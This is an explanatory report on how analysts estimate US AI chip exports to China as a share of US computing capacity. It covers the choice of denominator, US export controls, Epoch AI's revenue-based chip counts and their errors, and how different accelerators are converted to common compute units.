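# Estimating AI chip exports to China as a share of US computing capacity

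## What the share compares and why it is quoted

The share of US computing capacity exported to China is the computing power of the artificial intelligence (AI) chips that go to China divided by the computing power installed in the United States. Officials, think tanks and journalists quote it in arguments over export controls. US companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the US government decides which of them China may buy. People working from much the same data quote very different values for the share, often because they divide by different quantities.

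The same batch of chips can be a large or small share, depending on what it is compared with. In January 2026 the US government opened a legal route for Chinese companies to buy the H200, a chip from Nvidia, the American firm that dominates the market, and the MI325X, a comparable chip from its smaller rival AMD. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that China could buy a mix of the two with as much computing power as about 890,000 H200s. By CNAS's estimate, that is half of what American customers had bought of the same two models. It would also be a very large addition to China's capacity, more than twice what CNAS expected Chinese factories to produce in 2026. But American customers moved on to faster chips from early 2025, so these two models make up only part of US computing power.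 The batch is a much smaller share of the total, perhaps a few percent once American customers have bought enough newer chips.

### Accelerators and compute

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a data-centre chip built for training or running AI models. The most common accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images for games, which takes the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once, and AI models need the same kind of work. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model's core work reduces to multiplying grids and lists of numbers, which suits the parallel design of a GPU better than that of an ordinary processor. In 2017 Nvidia added circuits called tensor cores for this job. The first version could multiply two four-by-four grids and add a third in one tick of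 the chip's clock. Each of the sixteen numbers in the answer takes four multiplications, each with an addition, so one tick covers 64 multiply-and-add steps.

Compute, short for computing power, is the peak rate at which a set of chips can perform such operations. A chip in a warehouse therefore has as much compute as an identical chip that runs day and night. Counting chips is not an adequate substitute because models differ so much. US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the TPP of Nvidia's B300, released in 2025, at 3.54 times that of the H200, so 100,000 B300s have about as much compute as 354,000 H200s.

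Governments are interested in compute partly because it is easier to count than talent or ideas. In VentureBeat's *Why the OECD wants to calculate the AI compute needs*, Jack Clark, a former policy director at OpenAI, compared compute to electricity and oil. He argued that it is difficult to make policy about a resource nobody measures, and that a country's compute is one factor in its AI capacity. Chips are also physical goods that a government can stop at a border. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, has justified its restrictions by the need to keep China from chips "critical for military advantage". According to CNAS, Chinese AI companies name the shortage of chips as the critical bottleneck to their progress.

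Compute is only one input to a country's AI ability, so no version of the ratio measures that ability directly. A country with a tenth of another's compute does not necessarily have a tenth of its ability. The Chinese firm DeepSeek, for example, reportedly relied on a few thousand H800s, chips that Nvidia had weakened to meet US limits, and its engineers made up for the chips' slower connections with better software.

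### The ratio and its four variants

The basic definition is:

share of domestic compute = compute exported to China ÷ compute installed in the United States

"Domestic" refers to location, so it includes a data center in Texas regardless of who owns it but excludes an American company's servers in Malaysia. "Exported" covers chips subject to US export rules, even if they are made in Taiwan, as the H200 is. "Share" is a little loose because chips in China are not part of the compute in the United States, so the figure could in principle exceed 100 percent.

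Both halves also need a date or a period. The stock of compute is everything in place at a given date, and the flow is what a country adds during a period. Exports are a flow, and analysts set them against at least four denominators:

- The share of the US stock divides exports by all the AI compute in place in the United States at a stated date. This is the nearest to what most readers would take the phrase to mean.
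- The share of US additions divides a year's exports by the compute that US data centres add in the same year, so that both halves are flows.
- The share of same-model purchases divides exports of one chip model by American purchases of that model, and leaves out every other chip in the country. The 50 percent limit in the January 2026 export rule is of this type.
- The ratio to China's stock divides exports by the compute that China already has, including Chinese-made chips. It measures how much a batch changes China's position and is not a share of domestic compute at all, although people often quote it in the same argument.

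A hypothetical example shows the range of possible figures. Suppose one chip of model X provides one unit of compute, and 600,000 of these chips go to China in a year. American customers have bought 1.2 million of them since the model's launch. The US stock of all AI compute grows from 5 million to 15 million units over the year, and China has 1.5 million units before the exports arrive.

| Denominator (all figures invented) | Units | 600,000 units as a percentage |
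|---|---|---|
| American purchases of model X since launch | 1.2 million | 50% |
| China's stock before the exports | 1.5 million | 40% |
| US stock at the start of the year | 5 million | 12% |
| US additions during the year | 10 million | 6% |
| US stock at the end of the year | 15 million | 4% |

Changing only the date lowers the share of the US stock from 12 percent to 4 percent. The invented growth rate is realistic, since CNAS says US compute has historically roughly tripled each year. If the stock tripled again, to 45 million units, the same exports would be 1.3 percent of it, even though China would have as many chips as before. The share of same-model purchases would stay at 50 percent if American customers had stopped buying model X. This is close to what has happened with the H200, whose cumulative US sales have levelled off.

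If no chips leave service, the share of additions is larger than the share of the year-end stock by a factor that depends only on growth. When the stock multiplies by *g* in a year, additions equal (1 − 1/*g*) of the year-end stock, so the share of additions is *g*/(*g* − 1) times the share of the stock. With *g* = 3 the factor is 1.5, which is why the table shows 4 percent of the stock but 6 percent of additions. If the stock grew by only 25 percent a year, the factor would be 5.

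Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, write that US data centres are already decommissioning H200s. Retired chips still count as purchases but are no longer part of the stock in use, so exports equal to half of all American purchases of a model could exceed half the number of those chips still in use in the United States.

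China's stock is just as hard to estimate, because Chinese companies also rent compute in other countries. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* quotes an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that this remote access supplies 24 percent of China's AI compute. If the 1.5 million units in the example are only the chips inside China, and rented compute makes up 24 percent of the full total, then that total is just under 2 million units and the 40 percent in the table falls to about 30. China's stock is also different from its production. The CNAS comparison with Chinese factories uses one year's expected output, about 390,000 H200-equivalents, and a batch twice the size of a year's output does not double the compute that China has built up over many years.

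The numerator is also ambiguous, because a chip can be licensed for export to China without being in use there. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that US officials cleared almost 900,000 accelerators from the two American firms for sale to Chinese buyers in the six months that ended in May 2026. That total is numerically close to the CNAS figure, but it counts approved chips, whereas CNAS estimated an upper limit in units of compute. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November 2026, waiting for permission to enter mainland China. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under those rules the chips had already reached China.

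### US controls since 2022

What US rules allowed at the time largely determines which chips belong in the numerator.

- In October 2022 BIS stopped exports to China of the most powerful accelerators, among them Nvidia's A100 and H100. The rule caught a chip only if it reached both a processing threshold and a threshold for the speed of its connections. Nvidia could therefore sell the A800 and H800, close copies with slower connections.
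- In October 2023 BIS tightened the thresholds and stopped the A800 and H800 as well. Nvidia could still sell weaker chips such as the H20, which it designed for China and which Tang and Tran describe as about six times less powerful than the H200.
- In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for the H20, which halted sales that had needed none.
- In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 and MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government, as a legal note on JD Supra records.
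- In January 2026 BIS put the new policy into a rule. For chips up to roughly the level of the H200, it replaced a presumption that BIS would refuse a licence with case-by-case review, under conditions that include the 50 percent limit.

Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the H200 decision cut the gap between the best chip available in the United States and the best that Nvidia could export from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. This compares single chips and does not show how many would be exported, which is why a limit on quantity matters and why the share gained importance in 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists, as one aim of its conditions, that the destination country's computing capabilities should not exceed those of the United States to the detriment of US security. That aim concerns the two countries'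 total compute, while the 50 percent limit compares shipments of a single product.

A further BIS rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres anywhere in the world that provide significant compute to companies with headquarters in China. Two days before the rule took effect, Nvidia told investors that it was no longer shipping its licensed H200-generation chips to China.

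### The lack of an official count

No government or international body appears to publish regular figures for installed AI compute by country using a common definition, so every published share is an estimate. In 2023 the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, reported in *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* that no country had data on its national AI compute capacity. The OECD's October 2025 working paper, *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, counts the regions in which major cloud providers offer AI chips to the public, which leaves out the clusters that companies build for their own use. The OECD calls this a step towards measuring national capacity in *The geography of AI compute*.

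China's government publishes a national total, which stood at 1.59 million petaflops of "intelligent computing power" at the end of 2025, according to the official report summarised in CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). One petaflops is a thousand trillion operations per second. The total is hard to compare with a US estimate unless both assume the same bit length, and it does not show how much of the capacity comes from imported chips rather than Chinese-made ones. The United States publishes no equivalent because private companies own most of the infrastructure and measure it by different standards, as The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) explains.

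Estimates by private researchers fill the gap. Digital Today reports that Epoch AI, a research group whose data CNAS also used, put the United States at about 75 percent of global AI compute and China at about 10 percent. On those figures, any batch of chips is 7.5 times as large a share of China's stock as of the US stock. The Star cites a range of 50 to 75 percent for the US share of global capacity, drawn from Stanford University's AI institute and other policy analyses. For a given world total, using 50 percent instead of 75 makes the US stock a third smaller and raises chip exports to China as a share of that stock by half.

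## Estimating accelerator sales from company accounts

Chip makers publish their revenue every quarter, but they seldom publish how many accelerators they sold, and figures for each model are rarer still. Nvidia has given a few cumulative totals, Amazon has given one for a single chip, and Google has given none for the chips it designs. Buyers disclose little more. In January 2024 Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 of Nvidia's main AI chips that year, but it never confirmed whether it did. Omdia, a market research firm, put Meta's purchases at 224,000, according to Epoch AI. Analysts therefore have to infer the number of chips, mostly from the amount spent on them.

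The most complete public set of estimates is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which gives quarterly figures from 2022 for Nvidia and from a year or two later for other makers. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in its Amazon figures, and later disclosures have shown that its doubts about the Amazon figures were justified.

### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

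Epoch AI starts from the revenue of Nvidia's data-centre division, which sells all of the company's mainstream AI chips. Nvidia splits this revenue into compute (chips and some of the servers that hold them) and networking (the cables and switches that connect them). Epoch AI uses only the compute revenue in its calculation.

| Nvidia's financial period | Data-centre revenue | Of which compute |
|---|---|---|
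| February 2022 to January 2023 | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion |
| February 2023 to January 2024 | $47.5 billion | $38.9 billion |
| February 2024 to January 2025 | $115.3 billion | $102.3 billion |
| February to October 2025 | $131.4 billion | $111.0 billion |

Nvidia did not publish the split for the first of these years, so the compute figure for that year is an estimate. Compute revenue includes income from software and from renting out chips over the internet, which was about $2 billion of roughly $100 billion in 2024. The researchers treat 95 to 99 percent of compute revenue as hardware.

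The next step, splitting the hardware revenue by chip model, takes more judgement. Nvidia does not publish a regular breakdown, but its executives give fairly specific hints when they present results to investors. They said, for example, that Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, brought in $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025. In the following quarter it made up "nearly 70%" of data-centre compute revenue. The split greatly affects the chip count because prices differ so much. At Epoch AI's average prices for 2024, a billion dollars of revenue corresponds to about 35,000 H100s or about 82,000 of the much weaker H20s.

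Nvidia has never disclosed how sales of its Hopper generation divide between the H100 and the H200, so Epoch AI counts the two together. This matters little for a worldwide total, since the chips have similar specifications apart from memory. It matters more for the 50 percent limit in the January 2026 export rule, which depends on American purchases of the H200 alone. The documentation mentions one analyst's prediction that the H200 would account for most Hopper sales from the second half of 2024, but this is weak evidence.

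The last input is an average price. Nvidia publishes no price list for these chips, so the researchers estimate price ranges from press and analyst figures.

| Chip | Period | Assumed price per chip |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2022–2023 | $10,000–15,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2023 | $27,000–35,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2024 | $25,000–32,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2025 | $22,000–30,000 |
| H800 | 2022–2023 | $25,000–35,000 |
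| H20 | 2024 | $10,000–15,000 |
| H20 | 2025 | $10,000–13,000 |
| B200 in a GB200 system | From late 2024 | $33,000–42,000 |
| B300 in a GB300 system | From mid-2025 | $38,000–49,000 |

Press reports put the price of an H100 anywhere from $20,000 to $40,000, partly because of confusion between the price of a chip and the price of its share of a server. By one estimate, a server with eight H100s sells for about 38 percent more than the eight chips alone. The right figure to divide revenue by is Nvidia's average compute revenue per chip. This is slightly above the price of a bare chip because Nvidia sells some complete servers, though firms such as Dell assemble most of the others. A 2023 article implied that server parts other than the chips made up less than 10 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

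Epoch AI also estimates the H200's price from the cost of its parts. The chip has 61 gigabytes more memory than the H100, which adds about $1,000 to Nvidia's costs at $10 to $20 per gigabyte. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so costs are about a quarter of the price, and the extra $1,000 suggests a price about $4,000 higher than the H100's.

Blackwell prices are harder to estimate because Nvidia sells most of these chips in racks of 72. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimated that a rack of B200s costs $3.2 to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per chip. The bank HSBC estimated $2.6 million, or $36,000 per chip. Some of this money counts as networking revenue and must be subtracted. Epoch AI chose a range of $33,000 to $42,000 per chip, which it describes in its documentation as a "somewhat unprincipled" widening of a narrower range.

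If all $11 billion of Blackwell revenue in the quarter to January 2025 came from compute, dividing it by a price of $37,000 per chip gives about 300,000 chips. Across the price range, the estimate runs from 262,000 to 333,000.

### Turning several ranges into one

The hardware share of revenue, the split between models and the price of each model are all uncertain. A Monte Carlo simulation accounts for this by picking a value for each input at random from its range, calculating the number of chips, and repeating this many times. The median result is the estimate, and the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is the 90 percent interval. Combining the extreme values of every input instead would give a very wide range, most of it improbable, because the inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes together.

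*AI Chip Sales Documentation*, by Josh You, Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman, gives, for example, a median estimate of 147,645 chips for the A100 in the first quarter of 2022, with a 5th percentile of 113,423 and a 95th of 191,482. The final digits are not meaningful and are kept only because unrounded figures add up slightly more accurately. Most intervals in the dataset are wider, and Epoch AI says the upper bound is typically about twice the lower.

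The interval is only as reliable as the input ranges. If the assumed Blackwell prices are all too high for the same reason, for instance, drawing more random prices from the same range will not reveal the error. The best test is to compare the result with a count from the company.

### The comparison with Nvidia's own figures

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in late 2025 that Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper chips for $100 billion up to October of that year, excluding China. That is an average of $25,000 per chip.

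Epoch AI's split of Nvidia's revenue gives a different figure, about $126 billion from Hopper chips, excluding networking. That would be 5 million chips at $25,000 each, or 4.2 million at $30,000. The researchers prefer the lower estimate because Huang is more likely to have rounded down to 4 million from 4.2 million than from 5 million.

This still leaves $26 billion to explain. Rounding alone would be a stretch, because it would mean that Huang dropped a fifth of the revenue. The documentation suggests several other causes:

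- Nvidia's revenue from complete servers may be in the $126 billion but not in Huang's figure. If server parts were just under 10 percent of the total, this would account for up to about $12 billion.
- Epoch AI sets sales of the L40, a cheaper data-centre chip, to zero, so its revenue ends up under Hopper. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 to $3 billion for 2023.
- Software and cloud income may be higher than assumed. Each additional percentage point, over all the periods in the revenue table, is worth about $2.6 billion.
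- The researchers may have assigned too little revenue to the older A100 or to Blackwell, although Nvidia's comments on those splits are fairly specific.

None of the first three is large enough alone, but together they might bring the total down to about $108 billion, which a chief executive could reasonably round to $100 billion. This reconciliation is plausible, but nobody outside Nvidia can confirm it.

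The chip counts are closer than the revenue figures:

| Sold up to October 2025, excluding China | Epoch AI's model | Nvidia's figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Both | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |

Huang gave a figure of 6 million for Blackwell, but he counted each die, or piece of silicon, as a GPU. Each Blackwell chip contains two dies in one package, so his figure equals 3 million chips. Rounding is a poor explanation for the gap, because 2.54 million chips contain about 5.1 million dies, which would round to 5 million.

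The small difference in the combined total suggests that the model assigned some revenue to the wrong chip generation, but this probably explains only part of the Blackwell gap. The model has 300,000 more Hoppers than Nvidia reported. At $28,000 each, they account for $8.4 billion, which would buy about 215,000 Blackwells at about $39,000 each, less than half of the 460,000 missing. Price may explain the rest. The average Blackwell would have to cost 15 percent less than assumed for price alone to close the gap. Epoch AI uses prices for the GB200 and GB300 systems, but chips sold outside those systems are slightly cheaper, as is the weaker B100. If customers bought many of these, the estimated number of chips would rise, but the average compute per chip would fall.

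The match for Hopper is also less independent than it looks. In January 2026 Epoch AI found a bug in its code that had made prices for 2024 and 2025 higher than intended. With lower prices, the Hopper count rose above the number Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the count almost back to where it had been. This was a sensible use of the evidence, but because Epoch adjusted the model to fit Nvidia's figure, the match doesn't confirm the model's accuracy. The Blackwell comparison is more informative, and there the method was off by about 15 percent.

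US rules bar Nvidia from selling Blackwell chips to China, so an undercount mainly lowers the estimated compute of the United States and other countries that can buy them. Any share of US compute calculated from these estimates would then be slightly too large.

### Google's TPUs and AMD's GPUs

Google designs its own accelerators, the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), but it sold none as chips until 2026, so there is no earlier sales revenue from which to estimate their number. Epoch AI instead uses the accounts of Broadcom, the American chip company that handles the TPU's physical design and orders its manufacture.

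Broadcom reported $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue for 2024. Its executives said that custom accelerators were 65 to 70 percent of its AI revenue, or $8 to $8.5 billion. Meta, the other main customer that year, disclosed spending about $987 million with Broadcom, which leaves $7 to $7.5 billion for Google. The 2025 estimate involves more guesswork. Broadcom's AI revenue was about $20 billion, of which custom accelerators were again about 65 percent, or $13 billion. If Google accounted for 90 percent of that, it spent about $12 billion. As a check, Google's total capital spending rose by about 75 percent in 2025, and the same increase in TPU spending would also give $12 to $13 billion.

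No TPU has a public price, so Epoch AI estimates what each version costs to make. It adds up the silicon, the memory, the advanced packaging that joins them, and parts such as the circuit board and power supply. It then adds Broadcom's profit with the formula:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

Broadcom's margin on TPUs is probably about 60 percent, with a plausible range of 50 to 65. A TPU that costs $1,000 to make would therefore sell for $2,000 at a 50 percent margin, $2,500 at 60 percent and almost $2,900 at 65 percent. The method gives a median price of $12,000 for the v7, the newest version in the documentation. Outside estimates for the same chip range from $8,000 to $13,000.

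The mix of versions matters more than the margin. The v6e costs Google about $4,100, so $12 billion would buy 2.9 million of them but only 1 million v7s. In January 2026, after consulting experts, Epoch AI assumed that production had moved to new versions faster than Epoch had previously thought. This raised the estimated number of TPUs by only 5 percent but raised their total compute, the figure needed to calculate a share of computing capacity, by 36 percent.

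AMD reports revenue for its data-centre division but usually does not say how much comes from Instinct, its line of AI GPUs, and how much from ordinary server processors. Epoch AI has two firm figures for Instinct revenue, which passed $1 billion for the first time in the second quarter of 2024 and exceeded $5 billion in that year as a whole. For 2025, Epoch AI infers Instinct's share of data-centre revenue from export restrictions, product launches and AMD's comments. Its documentation gives two different ranges for the third quarter of 2025, 35 to 50 percent in one place and 40 to 53 percent in another.

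These uncertainties add up quickly for AMD's MI325X, which the January 2026 export rule covers along with the H200. AMD's data-centre revenue was $3.24 billion in the second quarter of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that Instinct made up 25 to 40 percent of it, that the MI325X made up 15 to 40 percent of Instinct revenue, and that the chip sold for $10,000 to $20,000. At their extremes, these assumptions imply sales of about 6,000 to 52,000 chips. A simulation would give a narrower range, but sales of a single AMD model are much less certain than Nvidia's sales of a whole generation.

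### The Trainium2 error

The estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chip is the clearest example of one that turned out to be wrong. Amazon designs the chip for its own data centres, and the main user is Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. In early January 2026 there was no revenue series for Trainium chips and no official count, so You and colleagues started from the data centres that would house them. Satellite images and statements by Amazon suggested that two large sites, in Indiana and Mississippi, would together hold about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips that month.

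The researchers then had to guess what fraction of all Trainium2 chips were at the two sites. Anthropic had used some of Amazon's chips before the sites opened, and Amazon needed others for its own services. But Amazon's income from renting out Trainium2 grew by 150 percent in a single quarter as the sites came online, which suggests that they held most of the rented chips. The researchers settled on about half, which gave a total of 2.5 million chips, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million.

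On 5 February 2026 Amazon reported that it had "1.4 million chips landed". Epoch AI's original estimate was 1.8 times too high, and the true number was well outside its range. Epoch AI lowered its estimate to 1.4 million on 23 March.

The revised documentation shows where the error came from. Epoch AI now estimates that the two sites held about 1 million chips at the end of 2025 rather than 1.3 million, because the Indiana site had filled more slowly than Amazon's plans implied. The two sites also held about three-quarters of the total, not half. Overcounting the chips at the two sites inflated the estimate by about a quarter, and understating their share of the total inflated it by about two-fifths, for a combined factor of 1.8.

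The bank Morgan Stanley had already forecast production of 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2s in 2025, based on the packaging capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the chips. In January, You et al. wrote that this looked like an underestimate, but it now fits Amazon's figure well. In this case, an upper limit based on the supply chain was better evidence than scaling up from two buildings.

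Amazon's figure is also uncertain. On its earnings call, the company gave the number only as "over 1.4 million", and its word "landed" could mean either delivered or running. It also announced the figure five weeks after the end of the year to which Epoch AI applies it. The researchers suggest a margin of about 10 percent. They leave out the successor chip, Trainium3, for lack of evidence. There may be anywhere from 200,000 to a million older Amazon chips, but each has only about 30 percent of the rated computing power, so even a million would make up less than a fifth of Amazon's total capacity.

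The correction removed 1.1 million Trainium2s from the worldwide count. One and a half Trainium2s have about as much compute as one H100, so the count fell by about 730,000 H100-equivalents, or about 5 percent of the world total at the time. The error was larger as a share of US compute, because a large part of the known Trainium2 stock is in Indiana and Mississippi. It would have made exports to China look like a smaller share of US compute than they were.

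### Worldwide totals and what they leave out

Published totals differ mostly because they refer to different dates. Epoch AI's first release, on 8 January 2026 according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, put the cumulative total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Its Nvidia figures stopped at October 2025. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index gives 17.1 million for early 2026, according to Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*. Epoch AI's later documentation gives about 20 million, of which more than 10 million were sold in 2025.

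Sales at the end of that year were about 4.5 million H100-equivalents a quarter. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of the companies' sales, attributes 2.96 million of these to Nvidia, 976,000 to Google, 226,000 to AMD, 221,000 to Amazon and 132,000 to China's Huawei. At that pace, a total becomes outdated within months. In August 2026, *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, cited Epoch AI for "about 20 million AI chips" in the world's data centres. That figure was probably several months old by then, and it appears to be the total in H100-equivalents, which measure computing power rather than the number of chips.

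Data for 2026 are less complete. The total compute of all AI chips sold grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives the period as the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. This growth is slower than the average since 2022 of about 3.3 times a year, calculated in Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. It is close to the growth in quarterly sales since 2024, which Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* puts at about 2.5 times a year. The newest figures for an individual maker are for Google's TPUs. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 percent more than in the previous quarter, according to *Broadcom TPU shipments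 doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. Their total compute grew faster, doubling over the same period, because the newer versions are more powerful.

iXBT also reports that Blackwell chips provided half of the world's peak compute by mid-2026. The gap between the model and Nvidia's count therefore matters more than it did in 2025. If the model still missed 15 percent of Blackwell chips, and those chips were of average power, the world total would be about 8 percent too low.

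Company accounts help to count only some of the Chinese-made chips in the total. Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, is unusual in publishing unit sales, and it reported 117,436 units across all products in 2025. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,200 small chips for devices, a number it infers from their revenue, leaving about 110,000 accelerators. For Huawei, which is much larger, it relies on analysts, who disagree. Epoch AI estimates about 800,000 Huawei chips for 2025, while the US Commerce Department gave 200,000, a figure that may cover only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain.

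Several makers are missing from the estimates. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips, but most are probably older versions with a small fraction of an H100's compute. Microsoft's Maia and Intel's Gaudi are also missing, though Intel missed a 2024 sales target of just $500 million for Gaudi. Start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq are absent too, as are the graphics cards in gaming computers. Epoch AI believes the missing data-centre chips make up less than 10 percent of the world's AI compute. It acknowledges that its research on most of these companies was shallow, and that it relies partly on the argument that a maker as large as AMD would have attracted attention.

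Sales totals also overstate the compute in use at any given date. Epoch AI tries to count chips when they are delivered, which can be some time before a data centre switches them on, and it does not subtract chips that owners have retired. Retirements probably have little effect for now, since most of the stock was sold in the last two years. The installation delay affects the newest chips, which are a large part of the total because sales are growing so fast.

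## Converting different accelerators to one unit of compute

Calculating exports as a share of US capacity requires measuring both in the same unit, and the number of chips is a poor one. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) estimates how many recent Nvidia chips were in place worldwide at the end of 2025 and how much arithmetic they could do.

| Chips in place, end of 2025 | Number | Share of chips | Share of compute |
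|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 and H800 | 3.56 million | 44% | 33% |
| H20 | 1.46 million | 18% | 2% |
| Blackwell | 3.1 million | 38% | 65% |

The China-specific H20 accounts for almost a fifth of the chips but a fiftieth of the compute, so counting chips would overstate its contribution by a factor of about nine. IFP's figure for the stronger Hopper chips looks low, since Nvidia reported 4 million sales outside China alone by October 2025. However, adding a few hundred thousand chips would barely change the difference between the H20's share of chips and its share of compute.

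### The formula in the export rules

The full formula for total processing performance (TPP), the measure in US export rules, is:

TPP = 2 × multiply-and-add steps per second (in trillions) × bit length

The 2 is there because each step counts as two operations. Chip makers usually advertise operations per second, which already include the doubling, so in practice TPP is the advertised rate times the bit length. The H200 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and the H20 can perform 296 trillion:

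- H200: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832
- H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368

The H100 has the same arithmetic rate as the H200, 15,832. The H20's rate is 2,368, or 0.15 times as much, so about seven H20s have as much compute as one H100.

Many chips can work at several bit lengths, and the rules use whichever gives the highest TPP, as Del Sozzo and colleagues explain. For most chips the choice makes no difference, because halving the bit length doubles the speed and the two changes cancel out. Huawei's Ascend 910B, for example, is commonly quoted at 320 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 640 trillion at 8 bits, and its TPP is 5,120 either way.

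The rules count only dense operations, in which the chip performs every multiplication. Recent Nvidia chips can skip some multiplications by zero if at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. This can double the peak rate, and Nvidia often advertises the higher figure. It advertised the B200 at 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, but IFP uses a dense rate of 10,000 trillion for a B200 in a GB200 system. Few models have zeros in the right pattern unless developers put them there.

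Sparse and dense rates are easy to confuse. IFP lists a server with eight A100s at 5,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 625 trillion per chip. Epoch AI lists 624 trillion as the A100's 8-bit rate, which should be twice its dense 16-bit rate. IFP therefore appears to have used the sparse figure for the A100 and dense figures for newer chips. Using a sparse rate for the exported chips and dense rates for the American ones would double the calculated share.

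Regulators have struggled for decades to account for bit length. According to *Back to Bits* (2025), a US measure from 1991 adjusted for it with a non-linear formula, and one from 2006 emphasised 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists need but AI developers mostly do not. The paper argues that counting operations is no longer a fair way to compare chips, however regulators adjust the count.

### H100-equivalents

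Researchers more often use H100-equivalents (H100e), which are easier to picture than TPP. Epoch AI divides each chip's highest peak rate at 8 bits or more by the H100's.

| Chip | Peak 8-bit operations per second | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 trillion | 0.15 |
| A100 | 624 trillion | 0.32 |
| H100 or H200 | 1,979 trillion | 1.00 |
| B200 or B300 | 4,500 trillion | 2.27 |
| B200 or B300 in a GB200 or GB300 system | 5,000 trillion | 2.53 |

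The last two rows show that one model can have two rates, depending on the system it is installed in. Most Blackwell chips are in the larger systems, so using the lower rate for all of them would understate their compute by about 10 percent.

### Number formats and the weight of Blackwell chips

A number format sets how many bits a chip uses to store each number. Four bits can distinguish 16 values, eight bits 256, and sixteen bits 65,536. Shorter numbers let a chip do more operations per second but introduce more rounding, and too much rounding error makes a model worse. Hopper chips can calculate with 8-bit numbers but not 4-bit ones, while Blackwell chips can use both.

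At 4 bits, a B200 in an ordinary server reaches 9,000 trillion operations per second, twice its 8-bit rate. A B300 reaches 13,500 trillion, three times its 8-bit rate. Analysts can therefore give the same chip very different weights:

| Value in H100s or H200s | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Both chips at 8 bits | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| TPP | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Each chip at its fastest format | 4.5 | 6.8 |

4-bit arithmetic does not raise the B200's TPP, because the shorter bit length cancels the extra speed. It does raise the B300's, because that chip's speed triples when the bit length halves. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the B300 at 3.54 H200s rather than 3.4, which implies a slightly higher 4-bit rate of about 14,000 trillion operations per second.

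The right weight depends on how much of their work AI companies can do with 4-bit numbers. In December 2025, IFP knew of no flagship model trained this way, and most models still used 16 bits. Nvidia's researchers had reported good results from 4-bit training, but on a small model with 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). OpenAI's GPT-OSS mixed 4-bit numbers with longer ones, and IFP says this prevented the use of Blackwell's faster 4-bit circuits in training. IFP expected 4-bit arithmetic to become more common, so the 8-bit comparison may become less suitable.

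Hopper chips can also get part of the benefit of 4-bit calculation by storing a model in 4-bit form, which halves the data they have to move, and then calculating at 8 bits. When moving data is the bottleneck, this is almost as fast as calculating at 4 bits.

The number format has a large effect on IFP's estimate of how much new AI compute the United States and China would each obtain in 2026. If US companies exported no AI chips to China and nobody smuggled any, the American total would be 21 times the Chinese total with Blackwell chips counted at their 8-bit rate, and 49 times for the same chips with 4-bit arithmetic in full use.

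Six weeks earlier, IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) had put the advantage at 31 times, using TPP. It forecast that US companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026, with 75 percent going to the United States, and that Chinese companies would produce the equivalent of 167,000. The calculation is:

6.89 million × 0.75 ÷ 167,000 = 31

A chip without 4-bit arithmetic converts to 1.5 times as many B300s when compared at 8-bit rates as when compared by TPP. Dividing 31 by 1.5 gives just under 21, which matches the lower of the later results. A B300's rate triples at 4 bits, but the higher result is only 2.3 times the lower, probably because the American total includes chips such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2, which do not support 4-bit training.

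### What a peak rate leaves out

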